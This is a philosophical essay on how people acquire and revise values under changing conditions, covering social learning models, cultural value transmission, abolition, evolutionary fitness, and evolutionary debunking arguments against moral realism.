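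People do seem to have a drive like this. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-old babies a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads on a pillow. The babies pressed more and more often, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed a great deal. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of about 29,000 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players tended to choose combinations that were likely to produce elements with many further uses, as we would expect if people want empowerment.

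Empowerment measures how many states an agent can bring about, regardless of whether any of them is good. A prisoner with 20 switches, each for a separate lamp, has 20 bits of empowerment over the lamps. A starving woman who can either eat a loaf or leave it has only 1 bit over the loaf, but her choice matters far more. The measure also depends on what the agent can sense and how far ahead it looks, and someone has to choose both. An agent that counts only its own options can gain empowerment by taking it from others, as a landlord might from his tenants.

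Empowerment also gives an agent no reason to use its options. A graduate who turns down every job to keep the others open preserves her choices only for a while, and she never learns from any of the jobs what she would enjoy. Many of the things people come to value most also close off alternatives. A couple with a new baby can no longer go out, move abroad or sleep whenever they like. Their empowerment has fallen a great deal, but many parents would say they gained something that empowerment doesn't measure.

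## Learning new values from other people

A couple can't try parenthood for a month before deciding on it, but they can ask friends who have children. Learning from others saves much of the time and risk of finding out alone. It also lets a discovery spread within days to people who aren't related to the discoverer, whereas a useful gene spreads only to descendants. However, the people someone copies may have copied a habit that stopped being useful long ago.

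### Rogers's model of copying

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that an ability to copy others can evolve without making a population any better adapted. He imagined a species with two kinds of learner. Individual learners find out for themselves what suits the current environment, which takes time and can be dangerous, as when a rat tries an unfamiliar food. Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation, which is quicker and safer but may give them outdated information.

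Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 18* works through a version with simple numbers. Everyone has a basic fitness of 1, and the right behaviour adds another 1. Individual learners find the right behaviour half the time and always lose 0.2 by searching, so their average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Social learners pay nothing. In one generation out of ten, on average, the environment changes and all the old behaviours become wrong. If a share *q* of the population copies, the average fitness of a social learner is

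1 + 0.45(1 − *q*)/(1 − 0.9*q*).

| Share who copy | Fitness of social learners | Fitness of individual learners | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |

The first social learners do well because nearly everyone they copy has checked the environment recently. As copying spreads, social learners increasingly copy one another, and fewer people discover what works after a change. Selection favours copying until both kinds of learner do equally well, which happens when about 83 per cent of the population copies. By then the average is back to 1.3, the same as if nobody copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox because people usually think culture is the main reason for humanity's success.

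The population would do best if slightly more than half its members copied. But a member who learns independently could still gain by switching to copying, so selection would push the share of copiers above that level. Copiers are like birds that follow others to food and never look for any themselves.

Rogers also calculated that for nine in ten people to copy others and 95 per cent to behave in ways that suit their environment, the environment could change only about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years. He therefore expected people to learn for themselves where conditions change quickly, as in choosing which foods to gather, and to copy others where conditions change slowly, as with hunting techniques.

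### Copying selectively

Rogers assumed that each individual learns in only one way, copies at random and never improves on what it copies. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added learners who copy first and then learn for themselves if what they copied is unsatisfactory.

Suppose everyone in the example above learns this way. In the long run, about 82 per cent of each generation get the right behaviour by copying. The other 18 per cent search for themselves, and half of them succeed, so 91 per cent end up with the right behaviour. Searching lowers fitness by 0.2, but only 18 per cent do it, so average fitness is about 1 + 0.91 − 0.04 = 1.87, far above 1.3. In a simulation in *Rogers paradox a solution*, critical learners replaced almost everyone else. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy can fail if copying is very inaccurate, if the environment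 is highly variable, or if copying lowers fitness much more than learning alone does.

Cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar result in 1995 for learners who copy others when their own information is poor. Becoming Human's *Cumulative culture* illustrates this with toolmaking. A few people may happen to notice that heated stone is easier to shape. They can learn this easily and accurately, and everyone else can copy them. Most people then copy most of the time, yet average fitness rises because the people who learn for themselves are the ones who can do it well.

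Copying also lets people build up knowledge that nobody could discover alone. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the British explorer John Franklin's expedition, which set out for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and the whole crew died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

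Such knowledge is easy to lose. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but no longer knew how to make them. They relearned these skills about forty years later from Inuit who had migrated from Baffin Island.

Critical learning works only if people can tell whether what they copied is satisfactory. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, but nobody can taste them. A sceptical cook who left out a step would notice nothing wrong and might teach her children the quicker recipe.

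### How a changed society teaches new values

Amundsen already wanted warmth, food and a way through the ice, and the Netsilik taught him how to get them. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) ask how people learn from their society to want new things for their own sake. Their answer combines two kinds of learning.

The first is conditioned reinforcement, which led Skinner's rats to work for a click that had previously come with food. Similarly, a medieval French serf whose lord punishes disobedience might come to value obedience. Children can also learn this way by watching others. In a 1976 experiment, children who had seen other children receive a reward after a visual cue later worked to produce the cue, even though no reward followed.

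The other way to learn values is to imitate what people want. In an experiment published in 2008, Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs did not improve the children's performance. The children then saw others receive discs, and afterwards they did better when they could earn discs themselves. Rigoli and Lennon think the children adopted a goal they believed the others had. The experiment clearly shows that the discs became rewarding, but it is weaker evidence about why, since the children may have guessed that discs pleased the teacher.

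Rigoli and Lennon argue that when a society changes, some people learn new values from new rewards and punishments. Most people still have the old values, so anyone who imitates the majority will tend to keep them. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that this happened in the English textile industry at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A few employers who profited from new machines came to value innovation, while most went on imitating others who valued the traditions of the guilds. Imitation could also explain why some taboos last long after they stop bringing any reward.

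The experiments support each kind of learning separately, but the evidence for how they combine is mostly historical and open to other explanations. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, labour was scarce and peasants often revolted. Rigoli and Lennon, following several historians, suggest that peasants had come to want freedom. But peasants may have wanted it all along and now had a better chance of getting it. To decide between these explanations, historians would need to know what peasants wanted before the plague, but few peasants could write.

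Rigoli and Lennon think that imitation is useful because it stops values from changing too fast. This is plausible when most people have their own independent experience of the old value. But if a hundred villagers all copied one ancestor, their agreement is worth no more than that ancestor's opinion, as in Rogers's model. Also, nothing in this account ensures that imitation slows change by the right amount.

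In humans, both kinds of learning start from inherited dispositions, such as a liking for food or a tendency to imitate. Heylighen describes language models as acquiring values without any inherited drives. A model learns to predict the next words in human writing, and people mostly write things that their readers find morally acceptable. If asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will therefore almost certainly answer with a condemnation. Further training rewards the answers that people prefer. Heylighen calls the results "acquired preferences", because the model has no body to keep alive and no history of natural selection. He concludes that such systems have no desire for power. His account of learning does not fully support this conclusion, because human writing is also full of people who want power, and a model could learn to imitate them.

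### How a group's opinion changes what people enjoy

People can also come to value something just because they believe it is good. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that such beliefs directly change how things feel. He also argues that this ability evolved because our ancestors lived in tribes of about 1,000 adults who shared tastes, customs and rules. Anyone who didn't share them risked ridicule and might have trouble finding partners and allies. Children therefore had to acquire the tribe's values quickly, without testing each one.

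His evidence comes from several kinds of experiment:

- People enjoy the same wine more when they believe it is expensive, and activity in the brain's reward areas changes too.
- Children who simply heard that "Squarefaces" were good and "Thinfaces" were bad came to prefer Squarefaces. Repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect.
- People who join a group at random, perhaps with nothing in common except green T-shirts, immediately begin to favour its members.
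- In one study, researchers flashed lights on a screen and told people that they had just made an unconscious choice between two holiday destinations. People then rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly.

These results are good evidence that beliefs change feelings, but weaker evidence for an inherited ability to acquire a tribe's values. Wine drinkers may have learned that expensive wines tend to be better, so they could reasonably consider the price as well as the taste when judging a wine. Carruthers replies that some of these effects appear in children too young to have learned them in the usual way. He acknowledges that separate abilities might explain different results, and that nobody has tested his explanation of the choice effect.

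If he is right, personal experience is a less independent check on a group's values than it seems. Millgram treats pleasure as evidence that something is worth pursuing. But a recruit at a law firm where everyone admires long hours may enjoy them partly because the others do, and then take her enjoyment as proof that the work suits her. Critical learners have the same difficulty, because what they copy can change what they find satisfactory.

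Still, beliefs can only change feelings so much. Many early kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, had children sleep in communal houses away from their parents. The founders wanted to free women from housework and raise children who belonged to the whole community. In 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues found that 48 per cent of kibbutz infants who slept in communal houses were securely attached to their mothers, against 80 per cent of those who slept at home. Many parents disliked the arrangement despite growing up with the ideal, and by the late 1990s the kibbutzim had abandoned it.

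### How Britain turned against slavery

In a 2014 lecture, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used Britain's abolition of slavery to examine how a whole society can learn a moral lesson. She asked how the British had changed their minds and whether they had done so in ways that corrected known biases, because she did not want to start by assuming the right answer. People who profit from a practice can easily convince themselves that it is right, especially if those it harms have no power to challenge them. Anderson therefore thinks that moral argument is seldom enough by itself, and that protest also matters because it forces powerful people to listen.

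In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and many families stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved people. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica began a strike that turned into a revolt. This made it much harder to believe the planters, who had often described them as contented. In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

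Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment in living, in which people test a moral idea by putting it into practice. Planters had predicted that freed people would turn to violence or refuse to work. Full freedom came largely peacefully in 1838, but many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves, and Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half. Critics in Britain who judged the experiment by sugar output called it a failure. For anyone judging it by the freed people's welfare, their choice to leave was good evidence of how bad plantation life had been.

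This is a case of learning only if experience and argument caused the change. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery mainly because the Caribbean colonies were losing their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave system was still valuable when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Drescher's evidence makes abolition hard to explain by economic interest alone, which supports Anderson. But the British did not learn the lesson thoroughly, since planters soon brought in workers from India on contracts that bound them for years, often under harsh conditions.

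### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that people can improve their tools by copying and experiment, but doubts that this works for shared norms. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, quotes a description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon quickly testing a technique. They had dug several holes to find an armadillo in its burrow, without success. One of them then tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the tunnel while the others listened above ground for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. If the idea had failed, they would have lost only a little time.

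They couldn't test a new rule for sharing meat in this way. If one hunter adopts it alone, he learns only what happens when he behaves differently from everyone else. The whole group would have to live by the rule for years to find out how it affects trust, feuds and the raising of children. For a similar reason, Rogers thinks his own model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, whose success usually depends on what other people do.

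Hanson argues that for most of history people changed their methods much more than their values. A new norm succeeded in the long run if communities that adopted it grew or if others copied them. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea had died out to estimate that a helpful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this kind of selection.

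Norms now change much faster. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4 per cent of Americans said they approved of marriage between black and white people, compared with 94 per cent in 2021. Hanson thinks that activists within a culture start many such changes. They compete to persuade people, but their success doesn't show that a culture with their norms will last. He adds that there are now fewer distinct cultures to compare, and that famine and war destroy them less often. If no other process reliably weeds out bad norms, he argues, cultures will drift towards norms that make them less likely to survive. Low birth rates are his main example.

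Poor societies still copy rich ones, which is a kind of selection, but it is hard to tell which norms made a society rich. When Japan's government began to copy Western countries after 1868, it adopted railways and a modern army, but it also put its officials in Western dress.

### How people can test norms

Hanson underestimates how many norms people can try on a small scale. The kibbutzim tested communal sleeping in a few hundred villages while most Israeli children still slept at home. The norm could fail without the villages dying out. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) point out that people can drop a cultural trait and take it up again within a lifetime, which they can't do with a gene. A norm's success therefore depends on how easily it spreads and whether people keep it, and communal sleeping was easier to spread than to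 keep going.

Differences in law allow a similar test in larger societies. From about 1970, many American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, in different years. In 2006, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used these differences in timing to compare states before and after the change. They estimated that the change reduced suicide among women by 8 to 16 per cent in the long run and domestic violence by about 30 per cent. They found these important effects within a few decades, but laws are easier to study than norms, and the comparison can't show what easier divorce does to a society over a century.

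Through argument, people can also recognise harms that selection among cultures would never remove. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and some of the societies that practised it grew and conquered their neighbours. It may have passed Hanson's test many times while making millions of people miserable. Enslaved people brought their experience into the debate through petitions and revolts, whereas that experience would have affected selection only if it weakened the society.

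These methods work best for harms that appear within a few decades and affect people who can complain about them. They work much less well for slow effects on a whole population. A woman who has one child may be happy with her life, and so may her daughter, and neither will notice any harm if their country's population halves. Hanson's worry is well founded here, because personal experience is a poor guide to such effects.

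The case for keeping an old norm weakens as the conditions that matter to it change. A rule that couples should have as many children as possible may have served farming villages where half of all children died, but nobody had tested it in cities where nearly all children survived.

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, come closer than most people to vetting changes the way Hanson would like. Their local congregations decide together which new technologies to allow, and their population doubles about every twenty years. They also rely on hospitals and markets that other people run, and their children usually leave school at about 14.

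## By what standard a new value could be correct

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees. He had little doubt that unmarried women would then think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. Male bees do no work in the hive, so the workers drive them out or kill them at the end of summer, before the colony has to live through the winter on its honey. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls.

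The example describes what people would believe under a different way of life, which doesn't establish that right and wrong themselves depend on a way of life. Those people might be mistaken, and even if they were right, a single principle could explain both their duties and ours. Suppose the bees kill their brothers because the colony would otherwise starve, and then a beekeeper starts bringing sugar syrup every autumn, so the killing no longer saves anyone. Bees that could reason might learn this and stop. If they stopped only because they lost interest, their values would have changed, but they would know no more than before.

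Richards, in *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation*, explains how a value can be relative and still be open to error. He compares value with colour, which depends on the object, the viewer's eyes and the light. On his account, a trait is good with respect to some function, for some creature, in some context. Feathers are good for keeping a penguin warm, but they would be no use to a tapeworm. Killing the males helps a bee colony survive when it is short of honey but is pointless when it has plenty of syrup, so anyone who judges the two cases alike is mistaken.

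This still leaves open which function matters. Richards ties function to survival and reproduction, but people also want to know whether a value makes their lives go well and whether it is right.

### Fitness

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values* treats fitness as the primary value. It accepts that nobody can derive values from facts about nature alone, but holds that values must be consistent with evolution. It defines fitness as the probability that our genes or memes (ideas and customs that people copy) will still exist in future generations. It considers happiness normally a sign of fitness, and says the two diverge mainly in the long run. For example, it holds that people should refuse opioid drugs that could make everyone perfectly happy, but only for a while.

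That is good advice, though people who care only about their own future happiness would give it too. Contraception is a better test. Suppose a couple use it to stop at two children when they could raise four. If fitness means copies of their genes, they are making a mistake. If it means the survival of humanity, which *Evolutionary Values* also treats as a goal, the answer depends on whether the world has too many people or too few. If memes count, a childless teacher with a thousand pupils may do better than any parent. Without a way to weigh genes, memes and humanity against one another, the standard gives no definite answer.

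Hanson reaches a similar view by asking why people value what they do. His example in *Your Deepest Value is Adaption* is someone who took up music early in life because people praised them for it. They now consider music one of their fundamental values, but their interest would probably fade if all the attention stopped. Hanson thinks every value depends on conditions in this way. The slowest and largest process that changes people's values is the evolution of genes and culture, so he concludes that their deepest value, if they have one, is adaption.

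This confuses the cause of a value with its object. A woman's love for her husband would probably fade if he were never kind to her again, but she doesn't love him as a means of getting kindness. Likewise, evolution may explain why people want food, company and children without being something they want.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues against adopting evolution's goal of inclusive fitness. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so when human ancestors became able to reason, they reasoned about how to get food, sex and other rewards. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about fitness. They have no interest in sex with contraception, and their grandmothers babysit until they become a burden, then kill themselves. People who learn what evolution selected for don't feel they ought to live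 like this. They judge evolution's goal by the tastes evolution gave them, and find it unattractive.

A real case makes genetic fitness look even less appealing as a standard. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating, partly because having hundreds of half-siblings could affect the children. By this standard, he is one of the most successful men alive, and nearly every other man should envy him. Parents don't seem to value their own children for passing on their genes either. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that parents would probably go on loving their children even if the children somehow gave up their genomes.

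People can still say that they "ought" to promote their fitness, in the sense that an engineer ought to use a stronger beam. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* makes a similar comparison and accepts that this sense of "ought" lacks the authority people usually attach to the word. The engineer ought to use the beam because she wants the bridge to stand, but a couple who don't want a third child have no such reason to stop using contraception.

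Hanson has a better argument in his December 2021 post *On Evolved Values*. People may choose not to compete for descendants, but tendencies like theirs will then become rarer. He predicts that after enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants. A single abstract aim would help them choose well in many environments, but a mess of particular desires would not.

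This helps predict which values may become common, but it doesn't show which are correct. The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, gave women and men equal authority and had several thousand members in the nineteenth century. They were also celibate, and only a handful remain. Their decline doesn't show that they were wrong about equality. But Hanson is right that anyone who wants a value to last has to ask who will hold it next. So fitness can limit which values are sensible to adopt without being the reason to adopt them.

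Fitness is an easy standard to transfer to a new niche, because having descendants means the same thing in every niche. However, errors take a long time to detect, since nobody has enough descendants to learn much from them.

Fitness also settles very little about morality. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, a discussion from early 2026, says that treating well-designed AI systems as if they were moral beings like ourselves is natural for people but maladaptive, because moral feelings evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. That may be true, but whether people owe such a system anything depends on other facts about it, such as whether it can suffer.

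### The good of a life form

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson judge a creature by the life of its kind. In 1995 Thompson examined sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs", which describe how a kind of creature lives. Such a sentence can be true even if most individuals don't fit it. Mayflies breed shortly before they die, although most die too young to breed. Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that these descriptions set a standard for individuals. By that standard, a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, and so is an oak with weak roots. Humans need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks promises without good reason is defective in a similar way.

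This standard differs from fitness. Foot thought that being unable to have children was a defect but choosing not to have them need not be, because a good human life involves more than survival and reproduction. A couple who use contraception to make room for other work may therefore be living well.

Bernard Williams doubted that human nature fixes one way to live. In *Morality* (1972) he pointed out that humans differ from other animals not only in reasoning but also in making fire, having sex in any season and killing things for fun. Anyone who wants to derive an ideal from human nature has to choose which of these traits to build on, and that choice requires some prior idea of what is good. Even people who all choose reasoning could use it as generals, scholars or monks.

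John McDowell raised a different difficulty in 1995. He imagined a wolf that gains the ability to reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can now ask why it should join in when it could rest and still take a share of the meat. It won't find the answer in what wolves need, because what is true of a kind may not be true of every member, just as humans have 32 teeth but a particular person may have 28.

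Foot could reply that humans are reasoning creatures, so people who ask for reasons are living as their kind does. This is true, but those people still need an answer, and facts about their kind don't supply one. McDowell thought a good upbringing teaches people to recognise reasons. They can then question any value they grew up with, but only by relying on the others.

For other animals, the life-form view offers no guidance when conditions change. A mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt is healthy and behaving as mayflies do, so the only remedy is to change the road. Humans are different because they have always changed how they live. If Millgram is right that people adapt to new niches by replacing their goals, then finding new goals is part of the human form of life, which therefore can't also supply a fixed list of goals.

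Some general needs carry over from one way of life to another. Babies need steady care, and everyone needs sleep, company and people they can trust. A society can therefore discover a mistake when its members do badly in ways that would be bad for any human. Many infants in communal kibbutz houses were insecurely attached, which was evidence of this kind. But a dancer can't use such evidence to decide whether to become a banker, since either life could meet all these needs.

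### Why an origin does not refute a value

Realists about value think that some evaluative truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If cruelty is wrong in this sense, it is wrong among both foragers and bankers, and someone who moves from one life to the other can keep the judgement. But natural selection helped shape people's values, and many philosophers have asked whether this origin discredits them.

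Losing the reason to trust an inherited value does not by itself show that the value is wrong. Suppose someone sees a clock that shows three, then learns that it stopped last week. They have lost their reason to think it is three o'clock, but it may still be three, and they can look at another clock.

The argument against evolved moral beliefs needs a further premise, which *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* sets out. Natural selection has to be "off-track", meaning that it had no suitable connection with independent moral truths. The conclusion is then that the beliefs are unjustified, not that they are false. The premise is needed because an evolutionary origin alone doesn't make a belief unjustified. Natural selection also shaped people's ability to notice cliffs, but nobody doubts for that reason that cliffs exist, since noticing real cliffs helped our ancestors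 survive.

The same is true of mismatch. The history of people's taste for sweetness gives them a reason to check how sugar affects them now, but only checking can show whether the taste is still a good guide. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) counts arguments from evolutionary origins among the best empirical arguments for changing values. Such arguments are most useful when they point to a particular value and a particular change in conditions.

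### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that if realism about value is true, natural selection did not steer people's values toward the truth. She starts from the premise that selection has had a huge influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers, and to return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of these tendencies.

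Street also imagines how people might have evolved differently. If they had evolved like lions, men might feel that some situations called for killing another man's children. If they had evolved like social insects, they might value their own survival only because it helped the community. She thinks selection worked indirectly, by shaping simple feelings that then shaped people's considered judgements.

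Realists must say whether this influence was related to the independent truths they believe in. If they say it wasn't, then most evaluative judgements are probably wrong, and any that are right are right by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides would reach Bermuda only by luck. Careful thought doesn't solve the problem, because people can test a value only against their other values, which have the same history.

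If realists say there was a connection, they have to claim that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. On the rival account, a judgement such as "I should help those who help me" spread because it linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex makes someone pull their hand away from a hot surface. She prefers this explanation for three reasons:

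- It is simpler. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children did so and left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true.
- It is clearer. A predator may eat someone who fails to notice it, but an independent moral truth can't, so it is hard to see how noticing one would help anybody survive.
- It explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of them reject on reflection. This tendency may have helped their ancestors, but its truth can't explain it if it isn't true.

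Street admits her evolutionary premise is partly speculative. Culture could also explain why so many societies teach people to return favours. But her argument doesn't depend on genes alone. She thinks any good causal explanation of people's values that leaves out independent truths creates the same difficulty for realists.

The claim that most values would be wrong is harder to defend. In 2014 the philosopher Katia Vavova argued that people who set aside every evaluative belief have no reason to think evolution gave them false ones, because they no longer have any idea which are true. If they keep a few, such as the belief that suffering is bad, then some of the beliefs evolution gave them seem to be true. Street could answer that this only assumes the lucky coincidence that realists need to explain. She is right that the coincidence remains unexplained, but the lack of an explanation doesn't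 prove that most values would be wrong.

Pain looks like the best example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks. Street disagrees, because she thinks a sensation counts as pain only if the creature automatically wants it to stop. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and it is hard to see why they should try to get rid of it. A realist could accept this and still hold that suffering is bad for a creature whether or not anyone *judges* it bad. This is a weaker realism than the one Street attacks, but it would allow a whole society to be wrong about a way of life that made its members suffer.

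Another common response is that Street's argument proves too much. As *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes it, if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it should also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils give us a reason to believe in evolution would then depend on our attitudes. Street thinks her argument does extend this far. Readers who find that absurd have reason to suspect a mistake in the dilemma, though the objection doesn't show where the mistake is.

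*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. One way to make the account plausible is to identify moral facts with facts about what makes cooperation work. Ancestors who could see which agreements would hold and which would cause fights had an advantage, and people who move into cities can find out what makes strangers trust one another there. But Street asks how anyone knows that these are the *moral* facts, since people would have to rely on their evolved values to decide. Successful cooperation also doesn't seem to be enough to make a value correct, since Jamaica's planters cooperated very well with one another while enslaving other people.

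### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch tries to explain the match between values and independent truths without saying that either caused the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposes what he calls a pre-established harmony. Two clocks may show the same time because the same person set them, even if neither affects the other. His explanation goes roughly as follows:

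1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured evaluative beliefs that led ancestors to do things that helped them survive.
3. People therefore tend to believe that such things are good.
4. Because survival is somewhat good, many of these beliefs are at least partly true.

The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes one evaluative truth to show that people can recognise others. He can reply that every basic way of forming beliefs faces this problem. Scientists who explain why eyesight is reliable, for example, have to use their eyes to read the instruments.

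The comparison is fair, but the result is less reassuring than it seems, because other creatures could give the same explanation of very different beliefs. A philosopher among Street's lion-like people could start from the claim that the success of one's own lineage is good, and conclude that evolution had given men true beliefs about killing other men's children. Enoch can say that this philosopher started from a false premise, but the lion-like people would say the same about Enoch. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that one version of the reply works only if we accept externalism about defeaters, which is roughly the view that whether something undermines a belief can depend on facts the believer isn't aware of.

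Enoch's explanation connects beliefs with truths through survival, so it supports only beliefs that helped people survive when selection was shaping those beliefs. If a belief no longer helps people survive, the explanation gives no reason to trust it under the new conditions. A person can still start from the premise that survival is somewhat good and work out what now promotes it. This can reveal some errors, but only about survival, so it can't help someone choose between two equally safe careers, even if they differ in every other respect.

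Cline raises a further objection to independent truths in *Big History, Value, and the Art of Continued Existence*, finding it striking that the universe should have contained principles for the conduct of intelligent creatures billions of years before there were any. Realists can reply that mathematical truths were also true before there were mathematicians. Cline answers that mathematics has applied to the world at every moment in its history, whereas these principles would have had nothing to apply to until intelligent creatures existed. This makes independent truths seem odd, but it doesn't show that there are none.

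A recent exchange raises the question of how much truths about value would help someone who has to choose. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson suggests that two groups with different evaluative concepts may still disagree about which concept marks a more natural division in the world, as scientists can disagree about how to classify things. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane accepts much of this but thinks ethics differs from science because conclusions about what is good also bear on what to do.

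Suppose foragers call a person good for sharing all their food at once, and farmers call a person good for storing it until spring. A forager who marries into a farming family may know exactly who is good in each sense and still have to decide whether to share the grain or store it.

### The agent's own standpoint

Street herself thinks that evaluative truth depends on the attitudes of the person it concerns. In the version she sketches, someone has a reason to do something if they would still judge that they have one in reflective equilibrium, the state they reach by adjusting their values in light of one another and of the facts until they all fit together. Natural selection helped give people the values they start with. It didn't have to track any independent truths because, on this view, nothing was valuable until living things began to value it.

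People can still be wrong. Suppose a man thinks that foreigners deserve less help than his neighbours, but also that people should get help according to need and that nobody should suffer for where they were born. If he would drop his view of foreigners after comparing it with these other values, then that view is mistaken now, even if he never makes the comparison.

This method can also correct values that no longer suit the conditions, because it takes account of facts. A bee that killed her brothers only to save the colony would learn that the syrup had made the killing unnecessary. A woman who grew up on a farm and now lives in the city may want six children, then realise that she wanted them mainly to help with the harvest and support her in old age. She now has no harvest and expects a pension. If she had no other reason to want them, her old value is outdated by her own standards,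 and contraception serves her well. The value may not be outdated if she finds that she also loves a crowded house.

But on Street's view, a person whose values all fit together has nothing to correct. That would include the bee if she valued killing her brothers for its own sake and nothing else she cared about counted against it. Sidgwick's superior bee would look for a milder solution only if she already cared about her brothers, or about something that led her to care. In 2009 Street discussed a similar example, a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture people. She accepted that he would have reason to do so, but added that he would be very unlike any actual human being and that other people would have every reason to stop him. Many philosophers take his having reason to torture people as proof that her view is false, because they are more certain that he is wrong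 than they are of any theory about why.

Human values seldom fit together so neatly, which is why reflection can change them so much. But agreement among a person's values can also be misleading, because several of them, like inherited teaching signals, may respond to the same outdated cue. The recruit who enjoys long hours because her law firm admires them might only grow more confident by reflecting on her values. She would learn more from a fact that had not shaped her values, such as how older colleagues who lived this way now feel about it.

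A harder problem arises when a new way of life changes the values someone would use to judge it. On Railton's account of a person's good, which Street counts as close to her own, something is good for a person if they would want themselves to want it, given full information. Street gives the example of Ann, whose good includes a long life because she would want to want one if she knew all the facts. If Ann's attitudes changed enough, a long life would no longer be part of her good. Likewise, a dancer who knew all the facts about both careers might choose dancing, but after becoming a banker she might choose banking with the same facts. Each choice would be right by the standard she held at the time, and neither standard can settle whether she should have changed.

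She can still ask how the change came about. If she came to love banking by doing the work, she can remember every step and still be glad she changed. A man who came to love a religious sect while its leaders hid the accounts and kept him away from former members might no longer be glad once he had read the accounts and met those members.
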